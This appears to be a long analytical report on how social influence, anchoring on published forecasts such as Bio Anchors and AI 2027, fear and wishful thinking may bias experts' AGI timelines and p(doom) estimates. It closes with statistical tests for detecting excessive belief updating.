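Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the population density of Switzerland. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, students in some groups saw the other members' answers or the average answer, while those in other groups saw neither. When students saw this information, their estimates drew closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate. An outsider who judged the group by how well its members agreed would have trusted it more after they saw the answers, without good reason.

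Later experiments were more encouraging. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) put more than a thousand people into online networks and varied who could see whose guesses. When everyone had equal influence, the average guess became more accurate, because people with worse guesses tended to revise them more. When everyone could see the guess of one central person, the group moved towards it, whether that made the average more or less accurate.

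Navajas and colleagues (2018) found an even larger benefit from discussion. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, then had groups of five talk and agree on answers. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. Group members could share reasons as well as numbers, and one group's mistakes didn't spread to the others.

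These results suggest that the harm comes less from discussion than from a few people having most of the influence. Clarke's survey looks more like Becker's network with one person at the centre, since so many respondents named Cotra. But all these experiments used questions with known answers, and some participants had useful knowledge about them. If nobody knows much about when AGI will arrive, there may be no well-informed minority to keep its estimates while the others adjust theirs. Four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament did not bring the two sides into agreement, so influence between camps seems to be much weaker than influence within them.

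### Anchoring on a published date

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen, whether or not they trust it. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

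Northcraft and Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, tested whether experts are immune to anchoring. They had estate agents in Arizona visit a house and gave them a thick packet of information about it, identical except for the asking price. Agents who saw an asking price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, while those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The gap between the valuations was about 41% of the gap between the asking prices. For students with no experience of the business it was about 48%, so expertise reduced the effect only a little. The agents seldom listed the asking price among the things they had considered.

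If published AGI dates had the same effect, a forecaster who had just read "2050" would give a date about eight years later than one who had just read "2030" (41% of 20). But part of the 41% may have been sensible deference, since sellers know things about their houses and an asking price therefore contains some information. A date from someone who has spent a year on the question does too. Unlike Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, a published forecast can influence people through anchoring and deference at once, and we can't separate the two from people's answers alone.

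Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, was the most likely anchor for timeline estimates in the early 2020s. The "anchors" in its name are reference points, such as the amount of computing the human brain does, that she chose to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much, with a median of about 2050. By "transformative" she meant software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20–30% a year, so anyone who repeated her date as a forecast of AGI changed its meaning.

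Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with getting most of its difficult assumptions right and traces the late date mainly to one input, the speed at which better algorithms make computing power go further. This input is also a small example of an expert adjusting from a starting number:

- Cotra began mainly with a study in which the computing needed for an image-recognition task had halved every 16 months, equivalent to a gain of about 68% a year.
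- She suspected that progress on transformative AI would be slower than on a narrow task, so she adjusted downwards, to about 30% a year.
- Later data from Epoch AI put the gain for leading AI systems at about 200% a year.

She gave reasons for the adjustment and said she had studied this part of the model least, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, her model had effective computing power growing 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

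Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model moved the median from 2053 to 2043. His report had the same error about algorithms as the earlier one, so the two were not independent support for a date around the middle of the century. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave 2030.

### Did Cotra's date pull other people's?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claims that Open Philanthropy's position on timelines centred on Cotra's 30-year median as late as 2020, and that bad timelines of this kind controlled how funders spent their money. He invited people to correct him, and several who knew the organisation did.

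One commenter on Yudkowsky's post said that many staff had median timelines under 30 years, and that most of the AI safety funding was probably aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines or higher risk. Another noted that Open Philanthropy had worked on the hypothesis that powerful AI could arrive within 20 years. Both commenters are sympathetic and are recalling what they believed years ago, so they may remember their earlier views as better than they were. But a funder can publish a median of 2050 and still spend most of its money on the chance that powerful AI arrives earlier, if it thinks the money will do more good there.

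The superforecasters don't seem to have anchored on Cotra's report at all. According to another reply, her model predicted training runs costing $1 billion in 2025. Two years after her report, superforecasters predicted that the most expensive run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. If they had given her numbers even moderate weight, they would have done much better.

Strong anchoring also has trouble explaining Kokotajlo's estimates. His median was around 2050 in early 2020, before the report, and 2030 by that November, soon after it came out. Lifland's date fell from 2060 to 2050 to 2038 while Cotra's fell from about 2050 to 2040. This pattern fits anchoring better, though both were watching AI improve faster than they had expected.

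People who copy a forecast also don't notice when it goes out of date, because they don't know which evidence should change it. When Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in 2022, people who had adopted 2050 and stopped following the subject had no reason to change theirs.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten have argued over whether Cotra changed her forecast to match other people's. One pointed out that she gave about five reasons for her revision, none of which was just a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Her model has so many adjustable inputs that a forecaster could find respectable reasons for almost any date. The same reader admitted that they couldn't show she had done this, and her original date did not follow the consensus. AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave 2060 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so Cotra expected AI to transform the economy earlier than most researchers expected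 machines to match them.

### The year in a title

*AI 2027* has reached many more people than Bio Anchors, and its most memorable number is the year in its title. As noted earlier, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing but not when they published. They kept the year partly because they had started with it. Another author explained in a comment under Ord's essay that changing a nearly finished draft to 2028 would have required a lot of rewriting.

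The team also regarded 2027 as roughly the most likely year, or *mode*. In a skewed distribution, the mode can be well before the median. Ord describes a later forecast of Kokotajlo's that peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median is 2030, and its 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Another commenter compared this to planning a project. The steps might add up to four months, but a sensible manager allows six because something usually goes wrong.

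Newspapers mostly missed this distinction. When the team updated its forecasts, several outlets, including the *Guardian*, reported that a leading expert had delayed his prediction, and implied that he had once been confident of 2027. According to AI Futures Project, some of them compared the old mode, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and starting from 2027 makes the change look about a year longer. Some reports also attributed to Kokotajlo a date based on Lifland's inputs.

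Ord expects that if 2027 passes without a transformation, people will treat the whole community's warnings as discredited. He thinks the public hears a named year as a deadline, whatever the forecaster meant. Yudkowsky says he disliked the title "AI 2027" for this reason but didn't object at the time. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected, and that he himself had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Others defended using 2027, arguing that people should hear about a serious danger that might come soon, even if it probably won't.

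None of this shows that the title changed anybody's forecast. In 2026, a year after the scenario came out, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still gave a median of 2050 for AGI. An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply by showing some forecasters the scenario under its original title and others the same scenario under a title without a year, then comparing their medians.

### Guessing what colleagues think

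People can also copy others' estimates because they worry about standing out. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that public talk of short timelines would attract people to build AI without convincing them that it was dangerous. Anyone who deferred to experts' public statements at the time was therefore relying on an incomplete account of what experts believed.

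*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) provides rare data on what experts think their colleagues believe. It surveyed 67 people in early 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants estimated the probability that such systems would exist by 2040 and predicted the median answer of their own expert group. They could earn more if that prediction was accurate.

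| Group | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers and other academics | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI experts believed that their colleagues were much more sceptical than they actually were, and this error of 18 percentage points was statistically significant. Caviola and Saad suggest that people may keep quiet about short timelines for social or professional reasons, which makes such views seem rarer than they are. But perhaps each expert felt better informed than the others, or forgot that enthusiasts were more likely to take part.

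If experts defer to what they *think* their colleagues believe, a mistake about those beliefs can reinforce itself. Suppose everyone in a group privately thinks 50%, believes that the others think 32%, and states the average of the two. They will all say 41%. That is nine points below their private estimate, although nobody has learned anything new, and it seems to confirm that their colleagues are sceptical.

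The professional forecasters made the opposite mistake, and the same process would have raised their answers. There were only seven of them, so their result could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI also overestimated other people's forecasts of risk. Pressure to conform therefore pushes each group towards whatever its members imagine is normal, rather than pushing all experts in one direction.

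One response to the digital minds survey shows how deference can go wrong. To estimate the chance of digital minds by 2030, the participant started from 0.1%, a figure in a 2023 paper by the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long. Sebo and Long had offered 0.1% as a conservative minimum and written that the real chance was much higher. The participant knew it was a lower bound, but a minimum chosen for the sake of argument is a poor starting point for a best guess.

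### Why defer at all?

The main argument for deference is that people's own estimates would usually be worse. A doctor or civil servant who needs a rough AI timeline can't spend a year building a model, and a date they invent in an afternoon will probably be less accurate than an estimate from somebody who has built one. Average forecasts also tend to be more accurate than individual ones, as they were in the 2022 tournament. Clarke asks people to say whom they are deferring to and how, but doesn't ask them to stop.

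Ord also argues that when informed people disagree as much as they do about AI, a forecaster who gives the others' views no weight must believe that all of them see things less clearly. He suggests that a reasonable approach would be to mix the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, who in 2023 gave very different medians for the automation of remote work. Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

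Deferring to people who disagree should make a forecaster less certain. Suppose one expert's forecast for AGI is centred on 2030 and another's on 2045, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. A forecaster who trusts them equally gets a mean of 2037.5 and a standard deviation of √(5² + 7.5²), or about 9 years. One commenter under Ord's essay, who gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, said that accounting for other people's views made his forecast slightly wider and its median a little later. Consulting five friends who have all read the same report can create false confidence, because their views are not independent.

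Refusing to defer can be just as tribal. Another commenter under Clarke's post described *anti-deference*, in which people become more convinced that AGI is near after hearing a sceptic they dislike, such as Gary Marcus, argue that it is far off. People make the same mistake when they lower their p(doom) because they distrust those giving warnings.

### Larger errors, in either direction

Suppose 50 forecasters make unbiased estimates with independent errors and a standard deviation of 10 years. Their average will typically be wrong by about 1.4 years (10 / √50). Now suppose they all read the same famous forecast, which is 10 years too late, and move halfway towards it.

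- Their average is now about 5 years too late.
- Their answers are half as spread out, with a standard deviation of 5 years instead of 10.
- An outsider who assumes that they are independent will expect the average to be off by only 0.7 years (5 / √50), so the real error is about seven times what the outsider expects.

If the famous forecast had been 10 years too early, the group's forecasts would have been 5 years too early and would have agreed just as closely. Copying creates false confidence in both cases, but the direction of the error depends entirely on the forecast being copied. A community that copies a well-calibrated forecaster may make its dates more accurate, though it will still overestimate how much evidence it has for them.

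The effect of deferring to a forecast also depends on what people believed before. If AGI arrives around 2030, Cotra's original date of 2050 was about 20 years too optimistic in the sense used here. Yet a researcher who had expected HLMI in 2060 became less optimistic by adopting her date, while one who had expected AGI in 2035 became more optimistic. If AGI takes until 2035, those who adopted Kokotajlo's median of 2027 when he still held it will have been too pessimistic, along with many others.

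## How fear and stress may shape the numbers

Fear of extinction could bias a forecaster's p(doom) in either direction. Frightened people may overestimate the danger, which would raise their p(doom), or avoid believing something they can't bear to think about, which would lower it. Psychologists have found evidence of both effects, though nearly all of it comes from people judging risks other than AI.

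### When fear raises estimates

In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a newspaper-style story about one person's death and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. The story raised estimates for unrelated causes about as much as for similar ones. It contained no information about how common these deaths were, so the readers' mood probably changed their answers.

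A lasting mood of this kind might help explain why people in the 2022 tournament who worried about AI also tended to worry about nuclear war and pandemics, though their short-run forecasts weren't extreme.

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that two unpleasant emotions had opposite effects on estimates of risk. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates, while angry people gave optimistic ones, much as happy people did. This was true whether people already had the emotion or the experiment brought it on. Lerner and Keltner explain that fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and out of one's control, while anger comes with a sense of certainty and control.

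*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* also reports that fear raised estimates of risk and anger lowered them, in a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the September 11th attacks. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion explained 60–80% of that gap.

The result for anger has since become less certain. Lu, Efendić and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's four studies online with 780 Americans. They measured how prone people were to each emotion and asked how likely 23 life events were, from a heart attack to a trip to Europe. More fearful people were again more pessimistic. Angrier people were slightly more pessimistic than average, but more optimistic overall once the researchers adjusted statistically for how fearful and happy they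 were.

Lu and colleagues found that, for bad events alone, anger was associated with pessimism even after the adjustment. An AI catastrophe is a bad event, so this result is more relevant, and it conflicts with the terrorism study. Perhaps anger lowers estimates when there is an enemy to defeat, but that doesn't help much in predicting how anger at AI companies would affect someone's p(doom).

Fear had a correlation of 0.36 with expecting bad events. For a rough idea of what that could mean for AI, we can suppose that fear correlates just as strongly with p(doom) among AI researchers.

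- In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more.
- If their answers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of odds, the standard deviation is about 2.6.
- A researcher who is one standard deviation more fearful than average would then be 0.36 × 2.6 ≈ 0.93 higher on that scale, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5.
- Starting from the survey's median of 10%, this gives 22%.

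That would be a substantial difference, but it's more likely to overestimate fear's effect on p(doom) than to underestimate it. Lu and colleagues didn't repeat the original study that induced emotions, so some of their participants may have been fearful *because* they expected bad things to happen. The participants were also judging their own chances of things like gum disease and divorce, and someone can be fearful about their own life without being especially pessimistic about humanity's future.

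### When dread lowers estimates

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested whether people convince themselves that a threat isn't real. They attached 60 people in Amsterdam to a device that gave mild electric shocks, set to each person's pain threshold. A striped pattern then flashed on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and participants had to say whether it tilted left or right.

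If the pattern tilted in the dangerous one of the two directions, the participant had a one in three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds. Their answer didn't affect the chance of a shock, and a correct answer could earn them money, so they had an incentive to report what they saw. The dangerous direction changed from block to block, so a general tendency to see patterns as tilting left couldn't explain the results.

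Participants identified 72.3% of the safe patterns correctly but only 68.6% of the dangerous ones. The team then ran online versions in which the threat was losing money.

| Threat | Participants | Safe patterns identified better by | Largest payment for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 60 | 4 points | €20 |
| Losing £0.10 or £5 | 221 | 17 points | £8 |
| Losing £1, with a memory task | 426 | 4 points | £10 |
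| Losing £1, with a task that allowed counting | 407 | 8 points | £10 |

The difference averaged 8.3 points across all 1,114 participants. The effect was strongest for the patterns that were hardest to see. In the shock experiment, it was about 8 points for those patterns and about 2.5 for the others.

Participants in the shock experiment also stated how confident they were, which is closer to giving a p(doom). On average they gave a 48.6% chance that they had seen the dangerous pattern, when the correct figure was 50%. That lowers the odds by about 6%, which would turn a p(doom) of 10% into 9.5%, a difference too small to matter much. But the monetary threats produced larger errors, and Engelmann and colleagues warn that the size of the effect depends so heavily on the setting that it probably can't be used to predict what happens elsewhere.

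### What paying for accuracy changed

Before running the experiments, economists would have expected people to fool themselves less when mistakes cost more. The team's own model makes this prediction:

wishful thinking = 2σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ)

Here σ is how much a person minds feeling anxious, *q* is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, and *Z* is how bad the shock would be. *M* is the payment for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to fool oneself, which increases as the evidence gets clearer.

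Someone could apply this formula to AI and conclude that we should expect an enormous amount of denial, because extinction makes *Z* very large, nobody can collect a prize for predicting it correctly, and the evidence is very unclear.

The experiments support only the part about unclear evidence. Raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious, but wishful thinking rose by only 2.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Raising the payment for accuracy, by a factor of 200 in some experiments, had no clear effect on the average participant's wishful thinking either. People did notice the higher payment, since they took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder.

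Payment seemed to help only when people could use the extra effort to get better evidence. In the last experiment in the table, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. Those who said they sometimes counted the dots showed less wishful thinking when the payment was higher. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time, so their answers could show little wishful thinking. The higher payment didn't reduce bias among those who never counted, who were more than half of the participants. People chose whether to count, so this is weaker evidence than the main result, but it makes sense that a person who has counted 54 red dots will find it hard to believe that most are blue.

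Forecasters can look up past results when they estimate next year's benchmark scores. They have nothing comparable to look up when they estimate what a superintelligence would do. A prize might make them think longer about that question without making them any less biased.

Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception is more like an automatic process than a weighing of pros and cons, and that people can deceive themselves less when the evidence is clear. If so, estimates of p(doom) are especially vulnerable to self-deception, because the evidence for them is so unclear.

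### Losses, gains and bracing for the worst

The earlier finding that people hardly raise the probability of outcomes they want came mostly from experiments in which they stood to gain something. Engelmann's team tested whether this matters by giving 600 people the same possible earnings, framed as either losses or gains. Half started with £16 and could lose £0.50 at a time, and the other half started with nothing and could gain £0.50 at a time. The people facing losses were about 14 points better at identifying the good pattern. Those hoping for gains were about 5 points worse at identifying it, so they were slightly pessimistic.

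The pessimists may have been hedging, because someone who says the winning pattern hasn't appeared will either win the £0.50 or have a chance of a bonus for being right. In line with this, the effect was small and no longer statistically significant among people who said they liked taking risks.

These results could matter for AI because AI could bring both losses and gains. A researcher who thinks mainly about losing everything they care about may be more prone to wishful thinking than one who thinks mainly about missing out on cures for diseases. However, an experiment involving 50 pence is weak evidence for this, and nobody seems to have tested the idea with AI forecasts.

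People also differ in how they react to a threat. Most participants in the first four experiments showed some wishful thinking, but some consistently showed the opposite bias. Bias in one half of a person's answers correlated at around 0.5 with bias in the other half, so these differences weren't just noise. A questionnaire measured *defensive pessimism*, the habit of expecting the worst to avoid disappointment. People with more of this habit tended to show less wishful thinking, but the link was weak and was statistically significant only when the analysis excluded participants who had found the instructions difficult.

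People who were more anxious showed slightly more wishful thinking, though this link was also weak. The studies of fearful temperaments would suggest the opposite. A gloomy mood may raise estimates of danger in general, while dread of a particular outcome may make people look for reasons to doubt it. That can explain at most part of the conflict, because the Americans who were afraid of terrorism gave higher estimates of the risk of terrorism itself.

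The shock experiment lasted a little over an hour and each threat was over in seconds, whereas people who work on AI risk live with the same threat for years. Wishful thinking was less than half as strong in the second half of the shock experiment as in the first. Participants might have got used to the shocks, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the memory experiment, wishful thinking grew over time. The recruitment message for the shock experiment mentioned the shocks, so the people who came were probably more relaxed about them than most. Similarly, people who can't stand thinking about extinction probably don't take jobs in AI safety.

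### Do people discount bad news?

People may also change their minds more readily for good news than for bad. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2011) asked people to estimate their own chances of suffering misfortunes such as Alzheimer's disease, then told them how common each one was. Participants changed their estimates more when the news was better than expected than when it was worse.

Punit Shah and colleagues (2016) argued that an unbiased person could produce the same pattern. For example, a man's healthy habits might give him half the average person's odds of getting a disease.

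- If he thinks the average risk is 20%, his own risk is 11.1%. He learns that the average is really 30%, so his own risk is 17.6%, and he raises his estimate by 6.5 points.
- If he thinks the average risk is 40%, his own risk is 25%. He learns that the average is 30%, and he lowers his estimate to 17.6%, or by 7.4 points.

He was wrong about the average by 10 points in both cases and followed Bayes' theorem both times, yet he seems to take more notice of good news. Shah's team ran five experiments, compared people's updates with what Bayes' theorem required, and found no evidence of optimistic updating. Engelmann and colleagues add that the original studies lacked the experimental variation that would have helped show whether wishes were responsible.

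Neil Garrett and colleagues (2018) found that people's preference for good news disappeared when they felt threatened, because they took more notice of bad news. This happened both in a laboratory and among firefighters on duty. The study used much the same disputed method, but Shah's argument is less able to explain why a threat would change the result. If the finding is right, a frightened AI researcher may respond to alarming evidence more appropriately than a calm one, or may overreact to it.

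Nobody has shown that AI researchers discount bad news. Dalrymple changed his mind substantially in response to good news, so we can't tell how he would have reacted to equally strong bad news. Leike's views have moved in both directions.

A researcher's low mood is no reason to think that they see the future of AI more clearly. *Depressive realism*, the popular idea that depressed people judge some things more accurately, comes from a 1979 study by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, in which students pressed a button and judged how much control they had over a light. The depressed students seemed to judge this more accurately, while the others overestimated their control. Amelia Dev and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with about 250 people online and 134 students and couldn't reproduce the result. In the online group, people with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control more.

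### What people in the field say

There don't seem to be any reliable figures for how many AI safety researchers suffer from distress or burnout. Survey respondents are often described as "worried" about AI, but this usually means that they gave a high probability of disaster or agreed that the problem was important. Neither answer measures distress, since someone who puts the risk at 25% may be less distressed than someone who puts it at 2%. A good survey of distress would also have to reach people who have left the field, since they may include those who suffered most.

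First-person accounts can suggest what might be happening to some people, though the accounts differ. In "Here's the exit", a 2022 LessWrong post, Valentine proposed that some readers' distress had an internal source and only later became focused on AI doom. Valentine argued that thinking about doom gives these people an explanation for their distress and prolongs it, so they should calm down before trying to work out how dangerous AI is.

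This may well describe some people. As a general theory it is hard to test, because its defenders can always tell a reader who denies being distressed that the distress is hidden. It is also not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

Yudkowsky's post about dying "with dignity", published on 1 April 2022, is about how people can stay motivated once their p(doom) is very high. He thought they would find this hard, since doubling a tiny chance of survival still leaves it tiny. He proposed that they aim to improve humanity's odds on a logarithmic scale, where going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as going from 1% to 2%. This lets people see their work as worthwhile without raising their estimate of success. If he is right that hopelessness reduces motivation, people who want to keep working have a motive to overestimate the odds of survival.

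Yoshua Bengio has described the opposite of Valentine's problem. He says he looked away from arguments about catastrophic risk for years, partly because he wanted to feel good about his research. Carlsmith has also written that his gut feelings lagged behind his beliefs, which is different from refusing to believe.

These accounts are useful as testimony, but they aren't measurements. People aren't very good at knowing why they used to believe something, and those who have changed their minds have a reason to find fault with their earlier reasoning. The accounts also come mostly from people who enjoy writing about their inner lives, so they probably leave out engineers who briefly felt dread and then decided not to think about it.

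### Does distress come before or after a high p(doom)?

Suppose a survey found that the most distressed researchers had the highest p(doom). Distress might have raised their estimates, or they might be distressed because they expect a catastrophe, which would be a fairly normal reaction. Something else could also have caused both, such as an anxious temperament or alarming news.

Selection into the field would make the survey even harder to interpret. Suppose people join either because they are prone to worry or because they have found a strong argument that AI is dangerous. The calm people in the field will then mostly have high estimates, because a strong argument brought them in, while some of the anxious people will have lower ones. Distress and p(doom) could therefore look unrelated or even negatively related within the field, even if distress raises estimates in the general population.

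No published study appears to have measured stress and AI forecasts in the same researchers over time. It wouldn't be difficult to run one. Researchers could answer a short survey every month about their stress, sleep, p(doom) and alignment timeline, and each answer could then be compared with *that person's own average*. This removes lasting differences between people, including temperament. Two equations would describe how one month's answers relate to the next month's:

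next month's p(doom) = *a* × this month's p(doom) + *b* × this month's stress

next month's stress = *c* × this month's stress + *d* × this month's p(doom)

The important numbers are *b*, which shows whether estimates rise after an unusually stressful month, and *d*, which shows whether stress rises after an estimate does.

| Explanation | What the monthly answers should show |
|---|---|
| Distress raises p(doom) | *b* is above zero, even when the stress comes from something unrelated to AI |
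| High p(doom) causes distress | *d* is above zero |
| An anxious temperament causes both | Anxious people score higher on both, but *b* and *d* are close to zero |
| Alarming news causes both | Both rise at about the same time, for many people at once |

More than one of these could be true. Distress and p(doom) might each raise the other, in which case both *b* and *d* would be above zero.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.1, the study would need about 780 independent observations. Ten monthly surveys of 100 researchers would give 900 pairs of consecutive months, or about 800 after allowing for each person's average. But one month's answers resemble the last month's, so the study would need more than 780. Researchers might also repeat the p(doom) they remember giving last time, so the survey should include some narrower questions they don't have a ready answer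 for.

The effect of news would be the hardest to separate from the effect of stress. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, many researchers might reasonably have raised their p(doom), and many might also have slept badly. If the sleeplessness came first and the higher estimate appeared in the next survey, the rise would be wrongly attributed to stress. Comparing people within the same month would help, since most of them saw the same news. Looking at stress unrelated to AI, such as a sick child or a burst pipe, would help even more. Those events aren't evidence about alignment, so if a researcher's p(doom) rose after one, stress would probably be the cause.

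An experiment would give a clearer answer. Organisers could offer a stress-reduction course that never mentions AI to a random half of the researchers immediately and to the rest six months later. If distress had been raising estimates, the first group's average p(doom) should fall compared with the second group's. But if dread had been keeping people from taking the danger seriously, feeling calmer might raise their estimates. Some researchers' estimates could rise while others' fall, so the organisers would need to look at individual changes as well as the average.

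## Detecting and correcting bias before the outcome is known

Some mistakes are visible in how a forecaster's estimates change, long before anyone knows the outcome. A forecaster who is confident that next year's AI will frighten them into doubling their p(doom) already has most of the information that will change their mind, so they should probably raise their estimate now.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) admits to a mistake of this kind. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet he became more worried when they did, as though part of him hadn't believed his own forecast. The 5% risk estimate in his 2021 report had a similar problem. He had given a 65% chance to powerful, goal-directed AI by 2070, so 5% overall implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed. On reflection, he expected that facing such systems would frighten him much more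 than an 8% risk would, so he raised the estimate.

Carlsmith explains that a rational forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of their next revision, as long as the possible revisions, weighted by their probability, average to zero. Suppose you are 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and you are about to open a newspaper that will report the result. You can be 99% sure that your estimate will rise by one point, but there is also a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the average revision is zero.

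Carlsmith borrows a more realistic case from Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell you so. So there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your estimated risk will rise to 10%, even though you will probably survive. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably survivable can likewise reasonably expect to worry more as it gets closer. But the missing sign justifies a rise only from 8% to 10%, so a passenger whose estimate jumps to 50% has either learned something else or started too low.

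The chance that a probability will ever grow *x*-fold can also be at most 1/*x*, since otherwise the average of the later estimates would be above the present one. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies this limit to a figure of one in five million from the philosopher David Thorstad, which leaves at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that puts the risk at 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should be at least 99% sure of never dropping to 99%.

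All this assumes that the later estimate will be better. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith trusts his future self on AI because he will have seen more of it by then, but he calls this a judgement call. He also warns against keeping an old estimate just to be consistent. If it was far too low, it's better to admit the mistake and change it.

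### How much changing one's mind is too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn the same principle into a statistical test. It uses two quantities:

- *movement*, the sum of the squares of all the changes in a probability;
- *uncertainty*, which is *p*(1 − *p*), so it is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the question will eventually have a definite answer, uncertainty must end at zero, so the total expected movement is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first estimate.

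The chance that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, and movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is their average, 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

The proof is short. When a probability goes from *a* to *b*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2*a* − 1)(*a* − *b*). The forecaster knows *a* before the news arrives, and *b* must equal *a* on average, so the expression averages zero.

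Here is an invented series of p(doom) estimates.

| Date | p(doom) | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | | 0.0900 |
| April | 25% | 0.0225 | 0.1875 |
| July | 15% | 0.0100 | 0.1275 |
| October | 30% | 0.0225 | 0.2100 |
| January | 20% | 0.0100 | 0.1600 |

Movement over the year is 0.065 and uncertainty has risen by 0.07, so the excess is 0.135. Movement so far is 72% of what the forecaster should have expected over the life of the question (0.09), but they are less sure of the answer than when they started.

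This is very weak evidence, even though it looks bad. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in an earlier version of the paper, show that a rational forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 1.64. Someone swinging between 10% and 30% every month would take three and a half years to reach that total. The imaginary forecaster from the start of this report, who said 33% on Monday and 66% on Thursday, would reach the equivalent threshold in about three months if they made two such swings a week.

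Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the story of a coordinated AI takeover sounds oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they are thinking about. If so, averaging a forecaster's answers over a month should give a better estimate than any single answer.

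The test is more powerful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others, so it seems to be a habit. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) found a far larger excess in Americans' expectations about their own wages, with movement at 518% of the fall in uncertainty.

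People whose forecasts move too much may still underreact to some evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most weekly AI news is weak evidence about human extinction, so we might expect p(doom) estimates to move too much in response. Yet the same people could underreact to something like the 2022 leap in MATH scores. Nobody seems to have run the test on a large collection of p(doom) estimates, and it would be harder to run than on geopolitical questions because the forecasters would all be reacting to the same few events.

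Even a perfect result wouldn't rule out optimism. A forecaster who says 0.1% every month for ten years passes the test, because the forecasts show no movement and no fall in uncertainty, and a forecaster who always says 99% passes for the same reason. The test can identify people who change their minds too much, but it can't be used to check whether a steady estimate is too low or too high.

### What Metaculus' changing dates can show

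Ord reported that the average forecast wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5. Five years of that drop came from time passing, so the forecast date moved about 40 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that the wait shrank this much even for definitions of AGI that include robotics. Much of the change had happened by 2023, and the date moved later again during parts of 2025 and 2026.

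If forecasters kept reacting too little to strong evidence, we would see a long run of revisions in one direction. By 2022, a Metaculus user could have guessed from the trend that the next year's forecast date would be earlier still. But it is very hard to prove from this series that forecasters made a mistake.

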